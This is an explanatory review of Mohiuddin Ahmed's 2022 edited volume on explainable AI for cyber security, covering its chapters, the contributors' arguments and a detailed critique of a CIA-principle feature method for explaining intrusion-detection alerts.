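# Mohiuddin Ahmed's edited books on explainable AI for cybersecurity

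## Which books has Ahmed edited, and what is in the one on explainable AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods meant to let people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. In cyber security, the output is usually an alert, such as a warning that an email is fraudulent or a file is malicious, and a person has to decide what to do about it. Mohiuddin Ahmed, a computer scientist in Australia, has edited several books on security. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security* (2022) is the one about explaining these outputs. He edited it with Sheikh Rabiul Islam, Adnan Anwar, Nour Moustafa and Al-Sakib Khan Pathan.

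Ahmed came to AI through anomaly detection, the search for activity that departs from the usual pattern in data. His 2016 survey of the methods for computer networks, written with Abdun Naser Mahmood and Jiankun Hu, has more than 1,600 citations in the Scopus database, according to his Adelaide University staff page, *APrf Mohiuddin Ahmed*. Much of his early research concerned collective anomalies, which are groups of records that are unusual together even though each record looks ordinary. A denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until it stops answering, can fit this pattern because each request looks normal. He edited the 2022 volume while at Edith Cowan University in Western Australia, and was still a senior lecturer there when the Australian Institute of Policy and Science profiled him in *Dr Mohiuddin Ahmed* (2025). He is now an associate professor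 at Adelaide University, where he works on ransomware, data analytics and the governance of cyber security.

### An alert without a reason

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or computer and raises alerts about suspected attacks. Suppose an IDS flags a company laptop. The model inside the IDS has received measurements of the laptop's connection, called features, such as how long it lasted, how many bytes went each way and the average packet size. The model turns these features into a score, say 0.97 for "attack", and the analyst on duty sees only that score.

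An alert may mean that somebody is copying the payroll, or it may just be the nightly backup. If the model is a neural network with a million internal weights, the analyst cannot tell which by looking inside it. Such a model is called a black box because people cannot readily follow how it gets from input to output. The problem grows with the number of alerts. A detector's false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, even a rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alerts a day, each with a score but no explanation.

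One remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training, usually by estimating how much each feature contributed to an output. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records how the model's score changes, and produces a short list of weights for the features that mattered most near that input. SHAP gives each feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the input's score and the model's average score. If the average were 0.10, SHAP would divide the laptop's difference of 0.87 among the features, perhaps assigning 0.60 to the bytes sent out, 0.20 to the hour and 0.07 to everything else.

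An analyst can use that. But the list is an estimate, and it can be wrong about the model even when it looks sensible. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output.

Chapter 4 of the 2022 volume uses another remedy, pre-modelling explainability, which means choosing or building understandable features before training so that the model is easier to explain. The chapter bases these features on the CIA principles of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security protects. An engineer who does this can hope for an alert that reads "threat to availability" instead of the list of packet statistics a conventional model would give.

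### The 2022 volume

Springer published Ahmed and colleagues' volume in April 2022 as number 1025 in its series Studies in Computational Intelligence. It has twelve chapters and 280 pages. Of the five editors, Islam co-wrote chapter 4, Anwar co-wrote chapters 5 and 9, and Ahmed co-wrote chapters 6 and 12.

| Chapter | Subject | First page | Does the title name explainability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past, present and future of XAI | 1 | Yes |
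| 2 | Overview of XAI for cyber security | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Practical and ethical challenges of AI | 59 | No |
| 4 | XAI aided by domain knowledge | 73 | Yes |
| 5 | Machine learning for classifying attacks | 93 | No |
| 6 | Performance of network intrusion detection | 113 | No |
| 7 | Real-time monitoring of threats | 141 | No |
| 8 | Network forensics | 171 | No |
| 9 | Hiding a user's location | 191 | No |
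| 10 | Radio fingerprinting of malicious tags | 213 | No |
| 11 | XAI for smart cities | 241 | Yes |
| 12 | XAI in healthcare | 265 | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues write in the preface that they aim to provide a single reference on the field's concepts, techniques, practice and open questions, and that the book's focus on explainability sets it apart from others on similar topics. They make stronger claims in the abstract, where they predict that XAI "is going to replace" black-box machine learning and deep learning. They also write that XAI is essential because traditional AI algorithms will not be able to deal with zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the defenders did not know about.

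Those two predictions need separate arguments, because a detector whose reasoning an analyst can follow perfectly may still miss an attack nobody has seen before. Catching a new attack depends on what the detector has learned about normal and hostile behaviour. An explanation might help indirectly, by showing an engineer that the detector relies on some accident of its training data, but the abstract does not include this argument.

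The table of contents also doesn't quite match the stated focus. Five of the twelve chapter titles mention explainability, and those chapters fill about 118 of the 280 pages.

### Two overviews and three chapters on catching attacks

The volume opens with its longest chapter, a 30-page review of XAI in general by Muhammad Usama Islam and five co-authors. Chapter 2, by Hind Khoulimi, Mohamed Lahby and Othman Benammar, is an overview of XAI in cyber security. In the preface, the editors describe chapter 1 as a holistic view of XAI and chapter 2 as a plunge into cyber security using AI. Both chapters are surveys meant to orient newcomers, and together they account for almost half of the pages on explainability.

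Chapter 5, by Andrew Mayes and Adnan Anwar, tests several machine learning models on two benchmark datasets to find which best recognises attacks. NSL-KDD descends from simulated network traffic of the late 1990s. TON_IoT is much newer and comes from a testbed of internet-connected devices; Moustafa and Ahmed published an evaluation of part of it in 2020. Mayes and Anwar test how well each model distinguishes attacks from harmless activity and, in a second task, how well it sorts activity into more than two categories. Their measures include accuracy, false alarm rate and training time.

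XGBoost performed best on both tasks, ahead of AdaBoost, random forest and others, according to the chapter's abstract. All three methods combine many decision trees, or similarly simple models, into one verdict. A random forest trains its trees independently and takes a vote. XGBoost builds them one after another, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. The result can be very accurate, but tracing one alert means following the laptop's row of numbers down every tree and adding up the results. So the chapter's recommended detector is itself a black box, and the abstract reports no measure of whether anyone can understand it. A fast version of SHAP for tree models already existed when the book came out, so explanations would have been easy to add.

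In chapter 6 (27 pages), Shahriar Usman Khan, Fariha Eusufzai, Md. Azharuddin Redwan, Ahmed and Saifur Rahman Sabuj analyse the performance of AI in network intrusion detection. The editors describe chapters 5 to 7 together as an in-depth treatment of intrusion detection. Adelaide University lists 13 Scopus citations for chapter 6 and 19 for Ahmed's healthcare chapter at the end of the book.

Chapter 7 moves from single detectors to monitoring a whole system in real time. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Real-Time Monitoring of Cybersecurity Threats*, Karie, Bin Sahri and colleagues (2022) survey the common threats, the weaknesses that attackers exploit most often and the monitoring tools now in use. They then discuss what AI can add, particularly how XAI could improve real-time monitoring. This makes the chapter the exception among those whose titles don't mention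 explainability. Judging by the abstract, though, they only discuss what XAI could do and report no experiment in which they explain an alert to anyone.

### Forensics, location privacy and radio tags

The same four authors, with Song Wang and James Jin Kang, also wrote chapter 8, *Network forensics in the era of artificial intelligence* (Yang, Johnstone and colleagues, 2022). Network forensics is the investigation of an attack, during or after the event, to trace it to its source and attribute it to a person, a machine or a network. The chapter reviews common attacks and the tools used to investigate them. These include IP traceback, which reconstructs the path that traffic took even if the attacker forged the source address, and attack graphs, which show how an intruder could get from one weakness to the next. They also include honeypots, which are decoy systems that exist only to be attacked,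 so that investigators can study the attackers. The chapter also covers intrusion detection systems and ways of analysing data without exposing the people in it.

Yang and colleagues end by discussing gaps in the research. They don't mention explainability in their abstract, which is a little surprising because the book is about explainability and an investigator who names a culprit will have to defend the finding to others.

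Chapter 9 has the most detailed results of the chapters here, though they have nothing to do with explaining a model. In *Obfuscation-Based Mechanisms in Location-Based Privacy Protection*, Wozny, Pan and Anwar (2022) ask how phone users can get restaurant recommendations or play location-based games without revealing exactly where they are. No method does this perfectly, because the service needs a location. Wozny and colleagues compare three approaches on London check-ins from Gowalla, a social network on which people shared their whereabouts.

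*Cloaking* replaces an exact position with a less precise one. The usual standard for it is k-anonymity, which requires each person's record to look the same as those of at least k − 1 others. This can fail if all k people were at the same clinic, because an observer learns about the clinic visit without needing to tell them apart. A stricter standard, l-diversity, therefore requires at least l different sensitive values in each group, and t-closeness requires the mix of values in each group to stay within a distance t of the mix in the whole dataset.

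*Perturbation* adds random noise, here under the rules of differential privacy. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The authors report a value of 0.8, so including any one person's data can make a given result at most about 2.2 times as likely (e^0.8 ≈ 2.2).

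*Spoofing* sends false positions along with the real one, and hopes that an observer cannot pick out the real one.

Differential privacy applied to logistic regression (a simple model that weighs features to return a probability) seemed to do best overall on privacy, usefulness of the data and overhead. K-anonymity came second. T-closeness protected privacy better than l-diversity but left the data less useful. Dummy locations were the simplest to set up and the easiest for an attacker to defeat. Wozny and colleagues separately discuss differentially private k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters without labelled examples. The clusters change with every query, and they think this could hide a device's position very effectively.

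That ranking comes from one city and one dataset, and the authors word it cautiously. In the chapter, AI is either a tool for protecting people or a system that runs on the protected data. The authors don't examine why the logistic regression produced its output, although it is one of the easier models to interpret.

In chapter 10, Biplob Ray and five co-authors discuss malicious tags in the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. A radio tag identifies itself by transmitting a code, so a criminal who copies the code can make a counterfeit tag. Radio frequency fingerprinting can detect counterfeits because no two transmitters are physically identical, and tiny differences in their components leave traces in the signal that are much harder to copy than a code. A classifier can learn those traces and flag a tag whose signal doesn't match its code.

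Seven chapters, 3 and 5 to 10, do not name explainability in their titles. None of the abstracts for chapters 5, 7, 8 and 9 describes explaining a model's output, and only the one by Karie and colleagues discusses XAI. The evidence for chapters 3, 6 and 10 is limited to their titles and the editors' one-line descriptions, which don't mention an explained model either. The full chapters may contain explanations that these summaries omit, such as a SHAP chart, but chapter 4 is still the better starting point for a reader who wants worked explanations of security alerts.

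### Ahmed's other edited books

AI is much less prominent in the later books. In 2023 Ahmed and Paul Haskell-Dowland edited a Springer volume on the security of smart cities, which use networked sensors to run services such as traffic and power. Ahmed co-wrote six of its chapters, and Adelaide University lists their subjects as smart-city security in general, cyberbullying, safe data repositories, misinformation, ambulance management and ransomware. None of the six titles mentions AI, but the chapter on detecting misinformation is the most likely to cover machine learning.

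Two books followed from CRC Press in 2024. *Ransomware Evolution* covers malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. *Psybersecurity*, which Ahmed edited with Guidetti and Speelman, is about the human side of cyber defence. He contributed a chapter to each about the people who run critical infrastructure. *Cybersecurity for Internet of Health Things*, edited with Choudhury, came out in 2025 and covers networked medical devices. AI is not the stated subject of any of these three books. It is harder to say how much AI their chapters contain, because machine learning is now so common in security research that it appears under titles that don't mention it.

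The most recent book, *Cyber Espionage and National Security Challenges* (2026), edited by Ahmed and S. D. Bachmann, moves almost entirely away from technical defence. It is a 182-page volume for policymakers, lawyers and government leaders, in the same Springer series as the XAI book. The abstract is about the limits of conventional security exercises, such as hiring testers to break into one's own systems, and the need for clearer law on cybercrime. Judging by the subtitle, the editors' alternative is wargaming, in which participants rehearse an attack on critical infrastructure as a military staff would rehearse a battle. The opening chapter, *Why is cyber espionage one of the top threats to Australia's national security?* (Saeed, Ahmed and Barkat Ullah, 2026), starts from a 2024 warning by Australia's domestic intelligence agency about espionage and sets out four challenges for investigators.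 Neither the book's abstract nor the chapter's mentions AI.

None of these books has "trustworthy AI" in its title. The closest phrase is "A Secure and Trusted Platform", in the subtitle of chapter 11 of the 2022 volume. A 2022 conference paper by Ahmed and others has "trustworthy" in its title, but it is about blockchain.

Ahmed has continued to write journal articles on AI, including a 2024 systematic review of AI for malware detection with Gaber and Janicke. AIPS lists explainable analytics for illicit cryptocurrency transactions among his research projects in 2025. That year, he, Gaber and Janicke also published detectors for zero-day ransomware and zero-day malware. Both use Transformer models, the type of deep neural network behind today's chatbots and a clear example of a black box. According to the abstract of the XAI volume, published three years earlier, XAI was expected to replace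 models of this kind.

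## Why do the contributors say defensive AI must be explainable?

The boldest claim in the 2022 volume's abstract is that XAI will replace black-box models. Most of the contributors' reasons for wanting explanations are more modest and do not depend on this prediction.

### Accurate but obscure

In the preface, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a neural network that is perfect at identifying phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. They write that people still can't see how the network works, so researchers should look for ways to give people "human-friendly" decisions.

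The example doesn't work because of the word "perfect". If a filter caught every fraudulent email and never flagged a harmless one, a mail administrator could delete whatever it flagged. She might still want to know what the fraudsters were after, but she wouldn't need to know that to decide what to do with the email.

The argument for explanation is stronger when the detector is very good but not perfect. Kabir, Hasan and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Smart City Application* (2021), a preprint of chapter 11, list neural networks that detected intrusions in test data with accuracies of 99.65%, 99.23% and 94.32%. They also describe how a model can go wrong later, when live data drift away from the training data, when it meets a problem outside its domain, or when it repeats unfair patterns from historical records. A accuracy score on test data doesn't show whether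 any of this will happen, but an explanation might. If a phishing filter gives most of its weight to one bank's logo, an engineer can guess that it will fail when the fraudsters choose another bank. The editors' best reply is therefore that nobody ever knows a detector is perfect, and an explanation is one way to look for flaws.

### Fast detection, slow response

Islam and Eberle (2022) make a more practical argument in the abstract of chapter 4, *Domain Knowledge-Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. An AI-based intrusion detection system (IDS) can detect an attack quickly, but where a person makes the final decision, the response still happens at human speed because the analyst has to understand the alert before acting on it. They call the lack of explanation a key reason for this bottleneck.

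Much of the chapter comes from their earlier papers. One of these, *Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2019), adds that delay gives an attacker more chance to exploit a newly discovered flaw.

Suppose an analyst needs twelve minutes to settle the alert about the company laptop. She spends four working out why the model flagged it and eight checking the backup schedule and phoning the owner. An explanation she understood instantly would save her four minutes. It would save more if it also showed her which check to make first, but nothing if it took four minutes to read. The only way to measure the saving is to time analysts at work. Islam and colleagues write that their results suggest a faster decision or response, but they timed only the algorithms, and no analysts took part.

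A security team could also let the IDS act without human approval. It could disconnect the laptop in a fraction of a second, and the team could read the explanation the next morning. Spam filters already work roughly this way, because losing a newsletter does little harm.

The contributors' best reply is that other mistakes, such as disconnecting a hospital's server because of a false alarm, do far more harm. Islam and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense regards explainability as a key stumbling block to adopting AI in many of its projects. Whoever decides which alerts may trigger an automatic response will want to know what the detector reacts to. This is a good but different reason for explanations, because people would use them in the weeks before an attack, when a few minutes hardly matter.

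### Manual checks in a smart city

Many of the devices in a smart city are cheap sensors without the computing power for strong security, so an attacker may be able to get in through any of them. Kabir and colleagues warn that the AI tools guarding such a network can mislead people or miss real threats. Staff may then have to filter out all the activity they know to be legitimate and examine the rest by hand. They argue that a black-box tool gives staff much less information for that work.

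Kabir and colleagues give the clearest example, which involves a heater on the electricity grid. When the heater switches off, the power supply may be too low, the room may have reached the right temperature, or the system may have predicted that energy use would exceed a limit. An operator who sees only that the heater is off cannot tell whether something has failed or the system is saving energy. They say that only an XAI model can handle this case. That claim is too strong, because a controller with three written rules could log which one it applied. Their better point is that a neural network may have no such rules to log.

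They propose adding a layer to the usual machine learning process to explain each result. If the layer exposes bias in the data, they write, people can correct it in that layer. An explanation could plausibly expose bias. It might show that a fraud detector gives great weight to a customer's postcode, and the bank might decide that this is unfair. But the bank would have to correct the data or the model, and dropping the postcode might not be enough if the customer's local branch carries nearly the same information.

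Kabir and colleagues also say that explainability trades off against accuracy, but two sentences later they say XAI can offer the highest level of accuracy, efficiency and explainability. If the trade-off is real, anyone who chooses the most explainable model gives up some accuracy. Post-hoc methods such as LIME avoid that loss, but they take extra computing time. The chapter reviews other people's work and contains no experiment that would settle whether the trade-off is real.

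Islam and colleagues offer a better defence. When they restricted their best model to features linked to the CIA principles, it lost less than half a percentage point on every performance measure, so the trade-off can be small enough to accept.

### Who answers for the decision?

In *Implications of Combining Domain Knowledge in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Islam and Eberle link opaque models to ethical and legal problems in decisions that affect people's rights and lives. They cite the European Union's "right of explanation" and a proposed US law that would require companies to check their systems for bias.

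Those rules fit a refused mortgage better than a suspicious packet, but a security alert can also affect a person. If an employer suspends someone for copying the payroll because a model gave her laptop's connection a score of 0.97, she can't do much with that number. Kabir and colleagues make the related point that a security tool is less credible in an investigation if it remains a black box and has no forensic value.

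Chapter 3, *Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Maglaras, 2022), is about ethics, but its abstract and keywords mention privacy and ethical design without mentioning explainability or accountability. In the abstract, Rice and Maglaras promise a critical evaluation of the practical and ethical challenges, and observe that most people meet AI in speech recognition, targeted marketing and face recognition without realising it. That observation is relevant to explainability because people can't ask for reasons from a system they don't know about.

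In the preprint of chapter 11, Kabir and colleagues write that using a black box for medical decisions goes against a physician's moral responsibility, because she may be unable to find out which factors it considered. Chapter 12, by Ahmed and Shahrin Zubair, is about XAI in healthcare and may discuss accountability, but the preface describes it only as an application of XAI.

Kabir and colleagues cite a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London in support of this view, but London argues against it. He points out that medicine already involves many decisions nobody can fully explain, and that proof of a tool's accuracy can matter more than an account of how it works. Kabir and colleagues' best reply is that a tool that is accurate on average can still be wrong about an individual patient, so a doctor who disagrees with it needs to compare its reasons with her own.

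### Ahmed's survey and the mortgage case

Ahmed had taken a more detailed position the year before the book, in a survey he wrote with three co-authors, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021). They try a range of explanation methods on one task, predicting whether a borrower will default on a mortgage. The data come from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, and include each borrower's credit score, unpaid balance and days behind on payments.

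For one borrower, the black-box model (a random forest) gave a default probability of 1.00. LIME's simpler model, built to imitate the forest on data similar to that borrower's, gave 0.99. Shapley values, the game-theory method that SHAP is based on, were then used to divide the difference between the forest's prediction and its average prediction of 0.53 among the borrower's features. The current unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference, and the other features together added 0.11.

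A bank could tell the borrower that. But two models can reach the same score for different reasons, so the close match between 0.99 and 1.00 is only limited evidence that they work the same way. Islam and colleagues warn that LIME sometimes gives very different explanations for two nearby cases, and that researchers don't agree on how large the neighbourhood around a case should be. They also write that LIME may be unsuitable where the law requires a complete explanation.

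They credit Shapley values with a more solid theory, but the exact calculation considers every combination of features, and k features have 2^k combinations. The intrusion data that Islam and Eberle use have 78 features, or about 3 × 10^23 combinations, so in practice software needs a shortcut or an estimate. It is also hard to say how much each feature contributes to the result when features are correlated, meaning that they usually rise and fall together.

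The survey also has a table of ten borrowers. Borrowers 5 and 6 both have no overdue payments, but borrower 5, with a credit score of 748, defaults, while borrower 6, with a score of 749, does not. A counterfactual explanation describes what change in the input would reverse a decision. For borrower 5, one more point on the credit score would be enough. A few paragraphs later, the same borrower is used to illustrate an adversarial attack, in which somebody adds that point to fool the model.

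Explanations are riskier in security than in lending because an intruder could use them to learn which small change would have avoided detection. Defenders can restrict who sees the explanations, though a leaked one could still help an attacker. Islam and colleagues add that adversarial examples can help defenders find hidden weaknesses before attackers do.

In their conclusion, Islam and colleagues say that post-hoc explanations can mislead people even when they seem plausible (Islam and Eberle repeat this criticism in chapter 4). They report that many researchers recommend simple models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, and they call for more work on adding domain knowledge. They also admit that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is, whom it is for, or how to measure how well people understand one.

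### Trust and trustworthiness

The contributors often speak of trust. In the survey, Islam and colleagues write that XAI improves understanding directly and increases trust "as a side-effect". Kabir and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which more than 60% of executives felt uncomfortable with black-box AI.

Users trust a system when they rely on it, but the system is trustworthy only if it deserves that reliance. Suppose a phishing filter misses 30 of every 100 fraudulent emails. Its maker adds a panel that explains each alert, and an analyst reads 70 sensible, accurate explanations, such as "the link leads to a website registered yesterday". She is impressed and stops her weekly check of the emails the filter let through. She now trusts the filter more, but it still misses 30 of every 100 fraudulent emails, and nobody checks for them anymore.

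An explanation can also lower trust, and this is the contributors' best reply. If the panel showed that the filter was reacting to the recipient's surname, the analyst would rightly trust the filter less, and an engineer could repair it. Islam and colleagues say that explanation methods can help uncover risks such as unfairness. But this makes a system more trustworthy only if somebody notices the problem and fixes it, and a rise in trust alone is not evidence that anyone has done so.

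### Replacement and zero-day attacks

The book abstract's claim about replacing black-box models is hard to accept as written. Islam and colleagues class 11 of the 17 entries in their survey's comparison of methods as post-hoc approximations, including LIME and SHAP. These methods explain an existing black-box model, so they cannot replace it.

A few of the survey's entries could replace a black box because they are models themselves: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, decision rules and nearest neighbours. The survey also covers the global surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one across the whole dataset. Islam and colleagues note that users could do without the original if the surrogate performs about as well. This is the best case for replacement, but somebody has to show for each task that the simple model is good enough.

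The zero-day claim by Ahmed and colleagues has a different problem, which is that explaining a score does not change it. Suppose an IDS raises an alert at any score above 0.50 and gives a new attack 0.03. SHAP could explain the 0.03, but nobody would run it, because the connection looks like ordinary harmless traffic. In *Evaluating Explainable Hybrid Intrusion Detection Models Under ZeroDay Conditions*, Ismail got the highest detection rates in a zero-day test by combining anomaly detection with deep learning, while SHAP and LIME supplied the explanations.

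Not all of the book's contributors agree that traditional AI will fail against zero-day attacks. Before introducing XAI, Kabir and colleagues write that AI and machine learning can already identify malware that exploits zero-day flaws and can use past data to recognise new types of threat.

The work behind chapter 4 contains two better replies. The first is the point about delay, though a faster response can help only after the detector has raised an alert. The second is Islam and colleagues' argument that features based on the CIA principles help a model recognise attacks missing from its training data. If they are right, the improvement comes from the choice of features, and a detector could benefit from it without showing anyone an explanation.

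## How does the book's main worked method explain an alert, and does it succeed?

In the abstract of chapter 4, *Domain Knowledge-Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Islam and Eberle object that post-hoc explanations come after the decision and that somebody can tune them to fit what people want to hear. The first objection is weak, since an accident investigator also arrives after the crash and can still find the cause. The second is more serious. A vendor might try several ways of explaining its alerts and ship the one analysts like best, even though those explanations may have little to do with what drove the model.

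Their alternative is pre-modelling explainability. Two of the earlier papers behind the chapter describe the method in full: the intrusion detection paper by Islam and colleagues, and a 2021 sequel in which Islam and Eberle try to measure how explainable the result is.

### From packet statistics to C, I and A

Both papers use CICIDS2017, a public dataset of simulated network traffic. Each record describes one flow (roughly one network connection) with 78 features and a label marking it as harmless or as one of 14 types of attack.

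Islam and colleagues start by deciding which of the CIA principles each attack threatens. In their scheme, denial of service threatens availability. A port scan, which probes a machine to learn what services it runs, threatens confidentiality. So do password guessing and Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory. Web attacks and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) threaten all three principles. Some of these choices are debatable, because an attacker who guesses a password can often change files as well as read them.

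The dataset's creators had already ranked the features that best identify each attack. Islam and colleagues keep the top three per attack, which leaves 22 of the 78 after overlaps, although their table lists only 21. They then label each feature with the letters of the attacks it helps identify. Average packet size is a top feature for distributed denial of service (DDoS), so it becomes "Avg Packet Size - A". Flow duration helps identify both denial of service and Heartbleed, so it gets A and C.

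A model can train on these 22 features or on three totals built from them. For the totals, Islam and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and give it a sign, v, which is +1 if the feature tends to rise with attacks across the dataset and −1 if it tends to fall. The confidentiality total is then

C = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + vₙcₙ,

where c₁ to cₙ are the scaled values of the features tagged C. The totals I and A work the same way, and a feature with several letters divides its value among them. Take an invented flow with a duration of 0.8 (tagged A and C), an average packet size of 0.5 (A) and a count of connection-opening packets of 0.1 (C), all with positive signs. If the duration splits evenly, C is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and A is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

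To explain an alert, they write the model's prediction as

P = b + the sum of the features' contributions,

where b is the model's average prediction, and then add up the contributions by letter. The company laptop's score of 0.97 might consist of an average of 0.20, plus 0.55 from C, 0.17 from A and 0.05 from I. An analyst who saw that would look for stolen data before she looked for a flood of requests, which is a real help.

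But those contributions come from iml, an R package that Islam and colleagues apply to a model they have already trained. The equation has the same form as SHAP's. The final breakdown is therefore a post-hoc explanation, and the chapter's criticism applies to it. Choosing the features in advance makes the explanation's words easier to understand and leaves fewer contributions to estimate, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimates are faithful to the model, which may still be a random forest.

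All five features marked I (integrity) in the table are also marked C (confidentiality) and A (availability). If a feature's contribution splits evenly among its letters, any evidence of an attack on integrity counts equally as evidence of an attack on the other two. If an intruder altered bank records without stealing anything or disrupting the service, the evidence in the alert could not point to integrity alone.

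### What "negligible" means in false alarms

Islam and colleagues sampled 300,000 records, trained six algorithms on 70% of them and tested on the rest. They balanced only the training data, using SMOTE, which creates artificial attack records that lie between real ones. The random forest did best. Precision is the share of its alerts that were real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raised an alert.

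| Features given to the random forest | Precision | Recall | False alarms per million harmless flows | Attacks missed, of 17,730 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 | 0.9965 | 0.9971 | about 860 | about 51 |
| 22 tagged features | 0.9920 | 0.9945 | about 1,970 | about 98 |
| Three totals | 0.9446 | 0.7985 | about 11,500 | about 3,570 |

The last two columns are not in the papers but are calculated from their published figures. In the full dataset, 557,646 of 2,830,743 records are malicious, or 19.7%. The paper gives 24.5%, which is the ratio of malicious to harmless records. At 19.7%, a million flows would include 197,000 attacks. With all 78 features, the forest catches about 196,400 of them. Its precision of 0.9965 implies about 690 false alerts on the other 803,000 flows, a false alarm rate of 0.09%. With 22 features, the false alarm rate is 0.20%.

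Islam and colleagues call the difference between 78 and 22 features negligible. That's fair for the scores, but false alarms more than double with 22 features. On a network with a million harmless connections a day, an analyst team that spends twelve minutes on each false alert would need 172 hours a day for the 78-feature model. If the tags cut the time to eight minutes, the 22-feature model would still need 263 hours. Explanations would have to cut it to about five minutes to match the 78-feature model's workload. The team could raise the alert threshold instead, but it would then miss more attacks.

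The loss was also larger for some other algorithms. Precision fell from 0.9155 to 0.8300 for the neural network and from 0.6996 to 0.5747 for the support vector machine, which separates attacks from harmless traffic with a boundary. The three totals worked better with extra trees, a more random variant of the random forest, which still caught 94% of attacks.

In the sequel, Islam and Eberle ask how much information the method loses. They use principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer combinations that preserve as much of the variation in the data as possible. In their data, 38 combinations cover all the variation in the 78 features. Much of the original data is therefore redundant, which probably helps explain why 22 features do nearly as well. They conclude that the loss is negligible, but this doesn't apply when the forest uses the three totals, because it then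 misses a fifth of the attacks.

### A score for explainability

Those three totals nevertheless get the best mark for explainability. Islam and Eberle score a method by

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I),

where Nᵢ is the number of inputs to the model, Nₒ is the number of pieces of information in the explanation, and the w's are weights. Here I means interaction, a number from 0 to 1 for how far the features' effects depend on each other. The idea comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on how many items people can handle at once, usually about seven.

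| Model | Nᵢ | Nₒ | I | Published E | E with weights of one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 features | 78 | 78 | 1 | 0.0085 | 0.0085 |
| 22 tagged features | 22 | 5 | 0.8083 | 0.1450 | 0.1457 |
| Three totals | 3 | 3 | 0.6803 | 0.3284 | 0.3288 |

They don't state the weights, but weights of one third each nearly reproduce their results. For the three totals, (1/3 + 1/3 + 0.3197) ÷ 3 = 0.3288.

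The formula does not measure whether the explanation is true or whether anyone understands it, so a useless detector could get a perfect score of 1. For example, a detector that used only the last digit of a connection's serial number, and listed that digit as its explanation, would get this score because it would have one input, one output and no interaction.

The score also depends heavily on how many pieces of information an explanation is said to contain. Islam and Eberle give no reason for counting five in the explanation for the 22-feature model, and counting 22 would lower its score to about 0.094. They also say SHAP would leave the original 78-feature model at 0.0085 because it doesn't shorten the explanation. But a programmer can easily print only the five largest SHAP values. The model would then score 0.071, more than eight times as high, though only the length of the list had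 changed.

A short list may well be easier to use. But Islam and Eberle call the score a proxy and leave studies with people to future work, so the score is not evidence that an analyst understands "0.55 from C" any better than a list of packet statistics.

### Attacks left out of training

To test their claim about unknown attacks, Islam and colleagues deleted one attack type from the training data, trained the model on the other 13, and counted how many of the deleted type's test records it flagged. They repeated this for every type. Some of the results, as percentages detected, were:

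| Attack left out | Test records | Forest, 78 features | Forest, 22 features | Forest, three totals | Naive Bayes, three totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 7,319 | 99.71 | 99.34 | 96.19 | 35.37 |
| Port scan | 4,973 | 99.90 | 99.94 | 66.28 | 100 |
| DDoS | 4,184 | 99.90 | 99.90 | 62.86 | 100 |
| SSH password guessing | 198 | 98.99 | 96.97 | 75.76 | 100 |
| SQL injection | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
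| Heartbleed | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

They write that the forest could detect a few unknown attacks only with the tagged features. Their example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, but the test data has only one record of it. Over all 14 attack types, the forest caught 17,635 of 17,730 left-out records with the 22 tagged features, 41 fewer than the 17,676 it caught with 78 features.

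The 22 features also came from a ranking that covered every attack, including the one that Islam and colleagues then deleted. An engineer facing a real zero-day attack would have no such ranking for it.

When the 78-feature forest had trained on every attack, it caught about 17,679 attack records (a recall of 0.9971). Oddly, deleting each attack in turn lowered that total by only about three. Some attacks still had a close relative in the training data. With Hulk gone, for example, the forest could still learn from three other denial-of-service tools. But port scans have no close relative there, and the forest still caught 99.90% of them. Perhaps they share some quirk of the dataset with other attacks, or perhaps the deletion didn't work as intended. Islam and colleagues published their code, so somebody could check.

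Islam and colleagues find the Naive Bayes result most interesting. Naive Bayes is a simple and very fast method that treats each feature as independent evidence. With only the three totals, it flagged all the left-out port scans and DDoS records, and about 72% of left-out records overall. But its published precision of 0.2687 means that, when trained on every attack, it flagged about 48% of harmless traffic, or 480,000 false alerts a day on the million-connection network. A detector that flags half of all traffic will catch many new attacks even if it has learned little about them. Islam and colleagues do warn about its errors, and recommend it only as an additional system whose results need a further check.

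### Errors in CICIDS2017

The dataset has serious faults. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), went back to the raw traffic and had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the records. Chapter 4, published the following year, does not cite their paper.

The largest fault was in how the software that built the flows handled the end of a connection. Each side sends a closing message when it has finished, but the software ended the flow at the first one and put the remaining packets into a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, and a model could learn to recognise them instead of the attacks.

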